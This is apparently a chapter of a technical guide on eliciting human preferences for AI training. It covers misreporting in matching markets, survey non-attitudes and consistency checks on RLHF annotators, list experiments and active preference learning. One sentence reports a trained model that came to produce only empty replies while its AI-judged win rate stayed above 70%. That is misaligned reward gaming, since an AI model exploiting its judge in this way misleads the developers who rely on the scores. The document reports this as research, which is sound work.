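Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found a way to detect false lists in real applications. Graduate psychology programmes in Israel adopted a version of deferred acceptance in 2014. Some offered the same place both with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. The scholarships were prestigious, had no conditions and paid up to 90,000 shekels (about $23,000) a year for a master's degree. The matching system kept applicants' lists secret, so they could ask for money without looking greedy. It is hard to see why anyone would prefer the same place without the scholarship.

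Yet of the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place at such a programme, 137 (19.5%) either ranked it above the funded one or left the funded one out. The organisers had advised applicants in every email and letter to be truthful, and had explained why on their website. The journal version of the study, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, adds that surveys suggest other kinds of misreporting that can't be detected from the lists alone.

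Asking people whether they misreported gives a poor estimate. In a telephone survey after the 2015 match, Hassidim and his co-authors reached 53 applicants who had submitted one of these plainly false lists, and only 29 admitted it. Of the 59 respondents who said they had ranked some programme higher or lower than they really wanted it, only 18 had submitted a plainly false list.

In a laboratory task, researchers can determine which outcomes people should prefer by attaching a payment to each one. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, did this with 1,714 American medical students who had just submitted their lists for real hospital training posts. The students ranked five imaginary hospitals, knowing that a place at each would earn them a gift card worth $50, $25, $15, $10 or $7.50. The researchers assigned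 places using the same procedure as the real match. Every student had some chance at every hospital, so the best list ranked the hospitals from the highest payment to the lowest.

About 23% of the students misreported their preferences. Most of these changed the order, and the others left hospitals out. The students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for those who ranked truthfully, though not all of the gap was due to their lists. Rees-Jones and Skowronek had given each student a random test score that affected her chances, and students with low scores earned less and misreported more. The behaviour seems to carry over to real applications. Of the students who admitted misreporting in the real match, 33% misreported in the experiment, compared with 23% of the others.

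### Confusion, strategy or fear of disappointment

Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer think applicants misunderstand the rule, which is why they put "strategic" in quotation marks. Many applicants seem to believe they can improve their chances at a programme by ranking it higher. In an anonymous survey of 367 applicants after the 2014 match, 18% agreed that ranking a programme higher gave them an advantage, even though the question included a reminder that it didn't. Applicants whom no programme would accept were also twice as likely as others to submit a plainly false list.

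The pattern also appears outside Israel. Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues (2017), in *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?*, reviewed evidence from several countries and found that misreporting tends to go with lower cognitive ability and with expecting stronger competition. Good advice may reduce misreporting. With other factors held equal, Rees-Jones and Skowronek's students were about 10 percentage points more likely to rank truthfully if they had taken advice from the official matching website. Advice from other students made no clear difference. But students weren't randomly assigned the website's advice, so those who sought it may already have been more careful.

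*Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) offers a rival explanation, in which applicants understand the rule. Someone who hates disappointment may still prefer not to ask for a scholarship she probably won't get. As evidence, the paper reports that the same people rank truthfully or falsely depending on the score the experimenter assigns them. One might expect people who misunderstood the rule to make the same mistake at every score, though a confused applicant might also rank tactically only when her chances look poor.

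Other experiments don't settle whether people misreport because they are confused or because they fear disappointment. Just before their students ranked hospitals, Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked a random half of them to name the one they expected to get. This should have made disappointment more vivid, but it had no detectable effect. In earlier laboratory work by the economist Shengwu Li, most mistakes disappeared when people took turns choosing from what was left instead of submitting a list. That result fits both explanations, because taking the best item left is hard to misunderstand and a person who can see what is available has no reason to fear a refusal.

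On either explanation, an operator who removes the gain from lying will still get some false answers. Suppose eleven stakeholders of the health assistant want caution levels of 0, 1, 2 and so on through 10, and the operator uses the median. Honest answers give a setting of 5. If the two who want 9 and 10 decide that nobody will agree to so much caution, and report 4 because it seems attainable, the setting falls to 4. This is further from what they want, and they could not have gained by lying under the median rule. Two in eleven is close to the share of false lists in Israel.

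Respondents may not learn from such mistakes, because many are harmless. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* cites an estimate from Hungarian university admissions that only 12–19% of plainly false preference lists harmed the applicant, although the average loss in those cases was $3,000 to $3,500.

### Signs of higher or lower risk

None of these studies measured stakeholders consulted by an AI developer, so their percentages don't transfer directly. An operator can get more relevant evidence by adapting the music experiment. The operator would randomly assign half of the respondents to a panel whose answers help set the assistant's caution level and half to a research sample whose answers don't, and tell everyone truthfully which group they are in. Since the two groups should have similar preferences, a large difference between their answers suggests that people respond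 differently when their answers have an effect. Comparing the share of 0s and 10s as well as the averages is useful because patients who exaggerate downwards and doctors who exaggerate upwards can cancel each other out in the averages. Some of the difference may come from people taking more care when their answers matter, so the test can't show by itself which group is more honest.

Without such a test, the operator has to estimate misreporting from the situation. Higher **stakes** should raise the estimate of deliberate misreporting. In the music experiment, the promise of recommendations led frequent users of streaming services to rate 4.7 more songs, but infrequent users only 1.5 more. But high stakes don't make people more accurate. Applicants in Israel misreported even when they had a scholarship and a career to lose.

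**Knowledge of the rule** can raise or lower the estimate. If the rule rewards exaggeration, respondents who understand it are more likely to misreport, and a sentence or two about the algorithm was enough to change how people used the music player. If the rule is strategyproof, the operator should worry more about respondents who don't understand it, especially those who expect to lose. Publishing the rule should therefore increase misreporting under an average and reduce it under a median, provided that people believe the explanation.

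A large **number of respondents** lowers the estimate of misreporting only if they act separately. Someone who supplies one answer in a thousand has little to gain from lying under pooled RLHF. But a professional body that tells two hundred of those thousand respondents how to answer is effectively one respondent with a fifth of the votes, and a far smaller share was enough to change a ranking in the leaderboard simulations. The operator should therefore count independent interests rather than accounts. Having many respondents also gives little protection where each answer mainly affects the person who gives it, as in a music feed or a matching market.

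**Repeated contact** lets respondents learn which answers work. In the music experiment, participants told nothing about the algorithm still rated about three more songs than those told that it tracked listening time, which suggests they brought habits from other services. Practice may help less when people misunderstand a strategyproof rule, though the evidence comes from a very small sample. Of 23 applicants in Israel whose lists could be checked in both years, 4 submitted a plainly false one in the second year, roughly the same rate as everyone else.

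## Checking that the answer expresses a preference

A respondent who has no view on how cautious the health assistant should be can neither lie nor tell the truth about it. Incentives don't help, because even a strategyproof mechanism has no truthful report to reward. Paying her for careful answers, which a later section covers, may persuade her to read both replies, and she may form an opinion as she reads, but if she doesn't, the payment can't elicit one.

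### Answers without opinions

Political scientists have argued for sixty years about whether survey answers express real opinions. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's answers in one round poorly predicted their answers in the next. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and were answering more or less at random. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes, and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

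*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same interviews to reject the claim that only 20–30% of Americans had real attitudes. Its main objection was that a person with a real attitude can answer differently at different times. For example, someone who cares about both taxes and schools might answer a question about public spending based on which one she has been thinking about that week. A changed answer is therefore evidence, but not proof, that someone has no opinion.

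### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to AI training data in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They sort annotators' answers into four types, with examples from PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies out of 100.

A **non-attitude** is an answer that carries no information about what the person values. For example, one annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such answers or give them less weight.

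A **constructed preference** is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, an annotator gave the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and then 54. The reply could reasonably seem balanced or evasive. Such answers are weak evidence of what a person prefers, and a better question might produce stronger evidence.

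A **measurement artefact** comes from a problem with the task, such as a confusing scale or a respondent who didn't read the reply. One chatbot just repeated the user's question, and the same annotator scored this failure 47 one time and 1 another time. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.

A genuine preference is the strongest evidence, though it can change if the person hasn't fully made up her mind. One annotator scored a chatbot's agreement with a political statement at 63 and then at 85. Ghafouri and colleagues think she probably cared about the issue but was undecided.

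### Asking the question again

One answer can't show which type it belongs to, so Ghafouri and colleagues compare a person's answers to questions that ought to get the same response. They propose four tests:

- Repeat the question later, which mainly detects non-attitudes.
- Reword it without changing its meaning, which mainly detects constructed preferences.
- Reverse the order of the replies, which detects people who aren't reading closely.
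- Ask different questions about the same value, which shows whether someone has a coherent position on it.

For the first three tests, the score is the share of questions on which the two answers match. Ratings can count as matching if they are within, say, 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale. For related questions, the score is a correlation.

Someone who misreads the question the same way every time will pass a consistency check. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing a few annotators about how they understood the wording. A liar can also pass, because she only has to remember what she is pretending to want. To detect lies, the operator of the example health assistant needs the experiment from the previous section, which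 compares people whose answers affect the assistant with people whose answers don't.

| What the respondent is doing | Same question later | Equivalent wording | Answers have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing without a view | Changes at random | Changes at random | Still random |
| Building a view on the spot | May change | Often changes | May change if she takes less care |
| Misreading the question | Usually the same | Changes if the new wording is clearer | Usually the same |
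| Lying for influence | Same | Same | Moves towards her real preference |
| Reporting a settled preference | Same | Same | Same |

The check in the last column can show that patients as a group exaggerate, but not which patients do, because each person is in only one half of the experiment.

### How inconsistent annotators are

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs of nearly identical prompts where the same annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In just over half of them the chatbot's replies were different, so the annotator may have liked one reply better. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, reply and model. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

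These figures depend on the researchers' judgment about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They thought nobody could have a preference about greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. They also looked only at inconsistent answers, so the 57% who appear to be guessing are a share of those 44 cases, not of PRISM as a whole.

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains ratings by people in the United States of how harmful it would be for an AI to fulfil various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar requests and judged that three of the pairs differed only in wording. On those three, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for much the same help in different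 technical language. Wording mattered less on a harmless topic. For two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, compared with 24% for the reactor requests.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

To see whether this inconsistency affects the overall result, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator in *PluriHarms*. They grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much an annotator's ratings varied within each theme. They then divided this by how much her ratings varied within random sets of requests of the same size. A ratio near 1 means that the theme makes little difference to how much her ratings vary.

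They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Both figures should be read with caution. The 13 points are the difference between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If both halves rated equally many requests, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only half that difference, about 6.6 points.

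The flipped verdicts come from a simulation. For each request, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority view on whether it was harmful, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. They drew from all the annotators, then from only the more consistent half, then from only the less consistent half. Compared with using everyone, the verdict changed for 17 requests with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, which would imply about 150 requests. If so, using only the more consistent half flips about 11% of verdicts.

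The inconsistency ratio is also a questionable measure of whether people have preferences, because it never compares two answers to the same question. Requests within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 20 to a mild request and 90 to a severe one may be making a careful distinction that she would repeat next week, yet someone who gives both 100 looks more consistent. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. An operator who filtered on this ratio might remove permissive people rather than people with no views.

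There is also some evidence that the ratings contain real differences between people. *PluriHarms* found that models adapted to individual annotators predicted their ratings significantly better than models based on consensus, which would be hard to achieve if the ratings were mostly noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering on their tests improves a reward model. They also found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well, so an operator can't avoid inconsistency by recruiting different people.

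### Are wavering answers worth keeping?

One response to these findings is that the standard methods already allow for inconsistent choices. A respondent who picks reply A 75% of the time has a weak preference for it, which a developer can train on like any other preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this preference corresponds to a utility gap of about 1.1. Economists call this kind of model a random utility model.

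Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, where a person gives different weight to legitimate considerations each time. But they say it fails when a person has no preference, or when her answers vary with something the model shouldn't learn. Suppose an annotator always clicks the left-hand reply, and the direct answer is on the left in three out of four pairs. She will also choose direct answers 75% of the time, although she doesn't prefer them.

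Randomising the order fixes that problem by turning her clicks into random guesses, which do limited damage. Suppose four fifths of respondents would pick a direct answer 90% of the time, and the other fifth guess. The share of direct answers falls from 90% to 82%, and the fitted utility gap falls from 2.2 to 1.5. The direct answer is still preferred, but the preference looks weaker than it is, which matters if the operator has to weigh it against something else. A more serious worry is that inconsistent answers might lean in one direction, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue they do in *PluriHarms*. Their evidence is the inconsistency ratio, which has the weakness described above.

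People sometimes improve their answers by changing them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people in repeated sessions to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same question about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when some considerations favored one patient and some the other. Models trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the participants whose answers were least stable than for those whose answers were most stable.

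Many participants relied on fewer of the patients' features as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers, or working out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

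### A check with ten repeated questions

Suppose the operator of the health assistant repeats ten comparisons a week later, each between a direct reply and a more cautious one, and switches which reply appears on the left. Someone who always clicks on the left will contradict herself all ten times, but without the switch she would seem perfectly consistent.

If a respondent picks her favourite with probability p each time, her two answers match with probability

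p² + (1 − p)²

The first term is the chance that she picks her favourite twice, and the second is the chance that she picks the other reply twice. If she is guessing, p is 0.5, so her two picks match half of the time.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) gives realistic values for how consistently a stable respondent answers. The researchers asked people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, with 82 participants, people chose the patient they usually favoured about 99% of the time in uncontroversial cases and about 86–88% of the time in controversial ones. Misclicks probably explain little of the difference, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in less than 2% of trials.

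| Respondent | Chance of picking her favourite | Expected matches out of ten | Chance of at least eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 50% | 5.0 | 5% |
| Honest, with a mild preference (utility gap of 1) | 73% | 6.1 | 18% |
| Stable, controversial questions | 86% | 7.6 | 56% |
| Stable, uncontroversial questions | 99% | 9.8 | Over 99% |
| Exaggerator who always picks the direct reply | 100% | 10.0 | 100% |

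Ten controversial questions don't separate guessers from stable respondents well. With a pass mark of eight, 5% of guessers and 56% of stable respondents pass. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, about 6% of guessers and 82% of stable respondents would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15–20 repeated items per annotator, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that people don't just remember their answer. Uncontroversial questions separate the two groups far better, but passing them shows only that respondents are paying attention, not that they have a view on the controversial ones.

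The exaggerator in the last row could be the patient who wants a caution level of 3 but answers as if she wanted 0. She always picks the more direct reply, even for symptoms where she would prefer a referral, and passes with a perfect score. An honest patient with a mild preference usually fails. Consistent answers already have extra influence under pooled RLHF, so if the operator also discards people who fail, he gives everyone another reason to exaggerate. He would do better to use low scores to find badly worded questions and people worth interviewing.

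The same problem arises when a developer keeps only strong preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to compare pairs of AI replies again after three days, and they chose the same reply as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had called one reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" answers, which were more reliable. But if stakeholders knew that only those answers counted, they would have a reason to call every reply they preferred "much better".

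Consistency checks are better suited to hired annotators, who may be careless but have no stake in the result. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compared these checks with grading annotators against experts' answers. In its model, self-consistency was often the better guide to an annotator's quality, especially when opinion was almost evenly split. The operator learns little from an expert's answer on such questions, because a diligent annotator could easily disagree with it.

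### Choosing the form of the question

The form of a question can also change the answer. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had annotators score replies from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The two methods gave different results for which reply was better in 58% of 500 comparisons. Ties, which are likely on a seven-point scale, may explain some of this, but the researchers think annotators also attend to different qualities when they see two replies together. Psychologists found a similar effect in the 1970s, when people chose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they had rejected.

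| Form | Burden on the respondent | What the operator learns | Room for exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one reply | Low, but she must decide what each score means | Strength of preference, if people use the scale in the same way | Large: she can give the highest or lowest score |
| Comparing two replies | Low for each pair, but the operator needs many pairs | Which reply she prefers; its strength only from repeated choices | She can't overstate one choice, but can choose too consistently or bury a rival |
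| Ranking several replies | Grows quickly with the length of the list | A full order: ranking four replies settles six comparisons | She can bury a rival, and further down a longer list |
| Free-text interview | High, and someone must interpret the answers | Reasons, exceptions and misunderstandings | No fixed limit, but an interviewer can question her claims |

Ranking can hide that someone has no preference. Suppose a respondent guesses in all three comparisons between replies A, B and C. One time in four, she will contradict herself, such as by choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. If she has to rank the three replies instead, she will always give a consistent order, even if she is guessing. The operator could have a few people do both tasks, and distrust the rankings if the comparisons are often contradictory.

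Interviews are too slow to collect thousands of answers, but ten or twenty can reveal problems that the other forms miss. A patient might say that she wants direct answers about medicines and a referral for chest pain, which a single caution scale can't represent. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend asking about separate qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and offering an "unsure" option without penalising people who use it. If many people choose "unsure", the question is probably unclear or asks for an opinion that few people have.

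### Answers people are embarrassed to give

A respondent with a clear preference may hide it because she worries about what someone will think of her. This is social desirability bias, and a strategyproof mechanism doesn't prevent it, because other people's approval depends on what she says and not on which caution level the operator adopts. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that this kind of bias occurs only if the respondent has someone's judgment in mind, believes they could find out her answer, thinks she knows which answer they prefer, and expects a different answer to have bad consequences for her.

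If the operator consults clinicians in a meeting, the emergency doctor's colleagues might overstate how much caution they want for fear of looking reckless. Members of a patients' group might understate it for fear of looking timid. These biases could cancel out in the average even though both groups' answers are distorted. Letting people answer privately, under a random code instead of a name, may be enough to remove the pressure to look good to others, but only if they believe that nobody can trace the code back to them. The code also lets the operator match each person's repeated answers.

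If they don't believe it, the operator can ask indirectly with a list experiment. He randomly divides respondents into two groups and gives the first a list of, say, four uncontroversial statements. The second group gets the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "The assistant should explain how to take illegal drugs more safely". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though the operator usually can't tell who they are.

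The extra privacy makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose 1,000 people take part, and each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing with each uncontroversial statement. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with 3 points if the operator asked all 1,000 directly. The list would be more accurate only if embarrassment shifted the direct answers by more than about 6.5 points. The operator can reduce this loss of precision by choosing the statements well, for example so that people who agree with one tend to disagree with another.

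Embarrassment usually has a modest effect on answers. Blair and colleagues compared thirty years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the bias was typically below 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some topics. They conclude that list experiments are far less accurate than direct questions at typical sample sizes. But the effect is sometimes larger, and they cite an earlier review in which 30–70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use under-reported it. A health service asking about drugs might have good reason to use a list.

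A list experiment estimates only the share of a group that agrees with a statement. It doesn't show which reply each person prefers, so a developer can't use the results as training comparisons. The developer could still run one on a separate sample to see whether the direct answers are badly biased, but would first need to check that people have an opinion on the subject, because the method of Blair and colleagues assumes that each respondent has a true answer to hide.

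## Choosing which questions to ask, and whom

Suppose the operator of the illustrative health assistant has 5,000 pairs of replies that people could compare, but can pay for only 500 answers. He could draw the pairs at random. In active preference learning, he instead picks each question for what he expects its answer to teach him. The procedure is a loop:

1. Start with a belief about the respondent's utilities: a best estimate and a measure of how uncertain it is.
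2. Score every candidate question by how much its answer should improve that belief.
3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Update the belief with the answer.
5. Repeat until the money runs out or the belief is precise enough.

Developers usually choose questions in batches, because refitting a model after every answer takes too long. But the fifty highest-scoring questions may all be versions of the same one. The method in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore also favours prompts unlike those it has already picked.

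### Three ways to score a question

Most scoring rules assume that a reply's utility is a weighted sum of its features. Let x be the list of differences between two replies' features, and θ (theta) the respondent's weights. The utility gap is then xᵀθ, the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its weight. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this gap into p, the probability that the respondent picks the first reply.

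**Uncertainty sampling** asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. The operator calculates p for each question from his best estimate of the weights and picks the question whose p is closest to 0.5.

**Expected information gain** separates two reasons why an answer might be hard to predict. The operator may not know the respondent's weights, or she may be nearly indifferent, so that even someone who knew her weights couldn't predict her choice. Only the first kind of uncertainty is worth paying to remove. The gain from a question is

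H(E[p]) − E[H(p)], where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H measures unpredictability in bits, from 0 for a fully predictable answer to 1 for a coin toss, and E averages over the values the operator thinks θ might take. If p is 0.5 whatever her weights are, both terms equal 1 and the gain is zero.

**D-optimal design** uses a quantity called Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer pins down the weights. For one comparison it is

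p(1 − p) xxᵀ

The matrix xxᵀ records which weights the comparison depends on. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. For the same feature differences, the operator therefore needs about 2.8 times as many answers to a 90–10 question as to a 50–50 question to learn as much. A D-optimal set of questions is the one that maximises

log det Σ p(1 − p) xxᵀ

where Σ adds up the information from all the questions. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. (One scheme for charging people for their influence, covered later, also chooses its questions this way.) Liu and colleagues warn that D-optimal methods often rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks.

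To see how the rules differ, suppose the operator estimates that a patient's weight on directness is 1, with a standard error of 0.5. Her weight on detail is about 0.5, but he has asked less about it, so the standard error is 1. He has three candidate questions:

- Question A compares two nearly identical replies, one of them 0.1 points more direct.
- Question B compares two replies that differ by 1 point of detail.
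- Question C compares a blunt reply with a very cautious one, 2.2 points apart in directness.

| Question | p | p(1 − p) | Increase in log det | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.249 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 bits |
| B | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.21 | 0.13 bits |
| C | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.08 bits |

Uncertainty sampling picks question A, which teaches the operator almost nothing because anyone choosing between near-copies will be close to 50–50, whatever their weights are. The other two rules pick question B. One answer to B lowers the standard error on detail from 1.00 to about 0.90, whereas one answer to C lowers the standard error on directness only from 0.50 to about 0.47. Questions like B become less valuable as the operator learns more about detail. After five answers to such questions, C has the higher score if the estimates themselves stay the same.

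### When the winner is already clear

D-optimal design can also waste questions. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that it considers how wide the range of plausible values for a utility gap is, but not where that range lies. If the operator knows that the gap between two replies is between 3 and 5, they already know which reply the respondent prefers. An interval from −0.2 to 0.4 is much narrower, but it includes zero, so the respondent could prefer either reply.

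Their rule scores a question by subtracting the size of the estimated gap from half the width of the interval. The first question scores 1 − 4 = −3 and the second scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the operator asks the second.

Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer answers than a rule based only on the width of the intervals. Suppose there are ten questions, each depending on a different weight, and nine of the weights are 1 while the tenth is 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the width-based rule needs about 10/0.1² = 1,000 answers to find every preference. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 10 + 1/0.1² = 110, because it drops the nine easy questions.

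Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies, training a linear reward model on top of a frozen language model with about 2 billion parameters. They chose questions in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The reward model predicted people's choices better when their rule selected the questions than when the questions were selected at random or by any of four other methods. With D-optimal design, the model improved quickly at first but then levelled off, while with uncertainty sampling it started slowly and nearly caught up.

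They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models scored the picks, and the results favoured the new rule, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

This rule suits an operator who needs to know only which reply each person prefers. If he wants to maximise the average utility of patients, pharmacists and doctors, he also needs to know how strongly each person prefers it. Suppose he knows only that the emergency doctor prefers a referral by between 1 and 5 units of utility. Under the rule, he would stop asking her questions, although he wouldn't yet know whether her loss from a direct answer outweighs the patient's gain.

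Choosing questions based on earlier answers also makes it harder to tell how certain the result is, because many standard confidence intervals assume that the choice of questions didn't depend on the answers. Zhao and Jun therefore have a second, more complex algorithm that asks all its chosen questions again at the end and bases the final estimate only on the new answers.

### Does selection beat random choice?

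Researchers first used active preference learning with robots and autonomous systems, in work that *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) traces back to 2017. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate reward model. The method draws a large batch of prompts and keeps those for which the model's replies are least predictable. It then generates two replies to each and keeps the pairs where the model's implied scores are furthest apart. GPT-4, in place of a human respondent, picked the better reply in each pair. With models of about 1 billion parameters, this raised the trained model's win rate by 1–6% on average.

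Keeping the pairs with the largest gap is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. Muldrew and colleagues reason that the model learns most when it is confidently wrong. In direct preference optimisation, the size of the correction depends on one minus the probability the model gave the respondent's answer. If the model gives both answers a probability of 50%, this factor is always 0.5. If the model is 90% confident, the factor is 0.1 when it is right and 0.9 when it is wrong, so the average is above 0.5 only if the model's confident predictions are wrong more than half the time. Pairs with a large gap may also differ more in content, which would make the correction larger, but the rule still looks best suited to a model that makes many confident mistakes.

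Later tests of the rule against random choice gave mixed results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with 10,000 training examples and three runs per setting. Xu and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics problems. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the task of predicting simulated people's choices to test a version of the rule based only on the gap.

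| Test | Source of the answers | Random choice | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 7-billion-parameter model (Oh and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 54.7% win rate | 49.0% win rate |
| Harmless replies, 1.7-billion-parameter model (Oh and colleagues) | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% win rate | 66.4% win rate |
| School mathematics after four rounds (Xu and colleagues) | Labels assumed correct | 34.6% solved | 39.4% solved |
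| Accuracy of preference data, one-fifth of answers bought (Ding and colleagues) | Simulated people | 85.5% | 82.9% |

The win rates in the first two rows are against the same model before preference training, so active selection produced no improvement in the first test. It also took 181 seconds instead of 9 for each round of choosing questions and training.

Oh and colleagues found that active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in the model's general abilities. In one setting, their 2-billion-parameter model lost 9.6 percentage points on standard benchmarks with random choice and none with active selection. But in another setting, a 3-billion-parameter model lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random choice. Each setting had only three runs, and results varied widely between runs, so this is weak evidence that active selection protects a model's general abilities.

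The AI judges could also be badly wrong. In one run, the model ended up producing only empty replies while its win rate stayed above 70%.

The rule may have done better in mathematics because the model had more to learn. It solved only 23.5% of the school problems before training, so it probably made many confident mistakes. But random choice was slightly ahead after the first round on a harder set of problems. In the test by Ding and colleagues, the model's confident predictions were probably mostly right, so collecting answers to those questions corrected few errors. Choosing the questions where the model was least certain gave 86.8%, better than random choice.

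An operator with a varied set of questions should therefore treat random choice as a strong alternative, and test any selection rule on a small sample first. Selection is more likely to help when many of the candidate questions are near-duplicates or have obvious answers, or when answers are hard to obtain. Three extra minutes of computing per round matter much less when an emergency doctor supplies the answers than when an AI model does. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so their results are not evidence against D-optimal design or Zhao and Jun's rule.

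### How the choice of pairs can change the winner

If people's combined preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, asking about some pairs more often than others affects how precise the estimates are but not which reply ranks first, given enough answers. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that it can also change which reply ranks first when the preferences don't fit the model. They study a variant of direct preference optimisation that ranks each reply by its average chance of winning against the other replies in the data, so its rank depends on which replies it is compared with.

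Suppose 100 people compare three replies to a question about illegal drugs: one gives frank safety advice, one gives standard advice and one is vague. Fifty people rank them frank, standard, vague; five rank them frank, vague, standard; and 45 rank them standard, vague, frank. The frank reply beats each of the others by 55 to 45, and the standard reply beats the vague one by 95 to 5. No set of Bradley–Terry utilities fits these results.

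| How often each reply appears (frank, standard, vague) | Score of the frank reply | Score of the standard reply |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 0.533 | 0.633 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.528 | 0.523 |

If all three replies appear equally often, the standard reply wins because it does so well against the vague one. If the vague reply appears only a tenth of the time, the frank reply wins, even though everyone answers honestly in both cases. A selection rule that avoids lopsided questions would compare the standard and vague replies less often, which takes away the standard reply's easy wins. An operator who uses such a rule to save money may not realize that it also influences which reply wins.

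A researcher who uses a rule to choose questions can correct for uneven selection by recording how likely the rule was to select each question and giving more weight to answers to questions it seldom selects. This works only if every question has some chance of being selected, so the researcher needs to choose at least some of them at random.

### Choosing whom to ask

People differ in how much their answers teach the operator. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each annotator a reliability score β (beta), so that the chance of choosing reply A over reply B becomes

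P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The information from an answer is then β²p(1 − p)xxᵀ. When two replies are nearly tied, an annotator with a β of 2 provides four times as much information as one with a β of 1. But if the replies are 2.2 units apart, the more reliable annotator provides only about half as much, because her answer is almost certain. The best person to ask therefore depends on the question, and some methods choose the question and the annotator together. Others let β vary by subject, so that a pharmacist could count as more reliable on medicines than on mental health.

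This works for annotators applying a shared standard but is risky for stakeholders. The formula gives everyone the same utilities r, so it treats disagreement as unreliability. If most respondents want referrals, a patient who consistently wants direct answers will look unreliable, and the operator will stop asking her.

Seeking out respondents with a high β could also reward exaggeration. A respondent with a β of 2 behaves exactly like one who doubles all her weights, which is how people gain influence under pooled RLHF in the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues. The operator may therefore send more questions to exaggerators, giving them a larger share of the labels. This is an inference from the two formulas, and neither group of researchers tested it.

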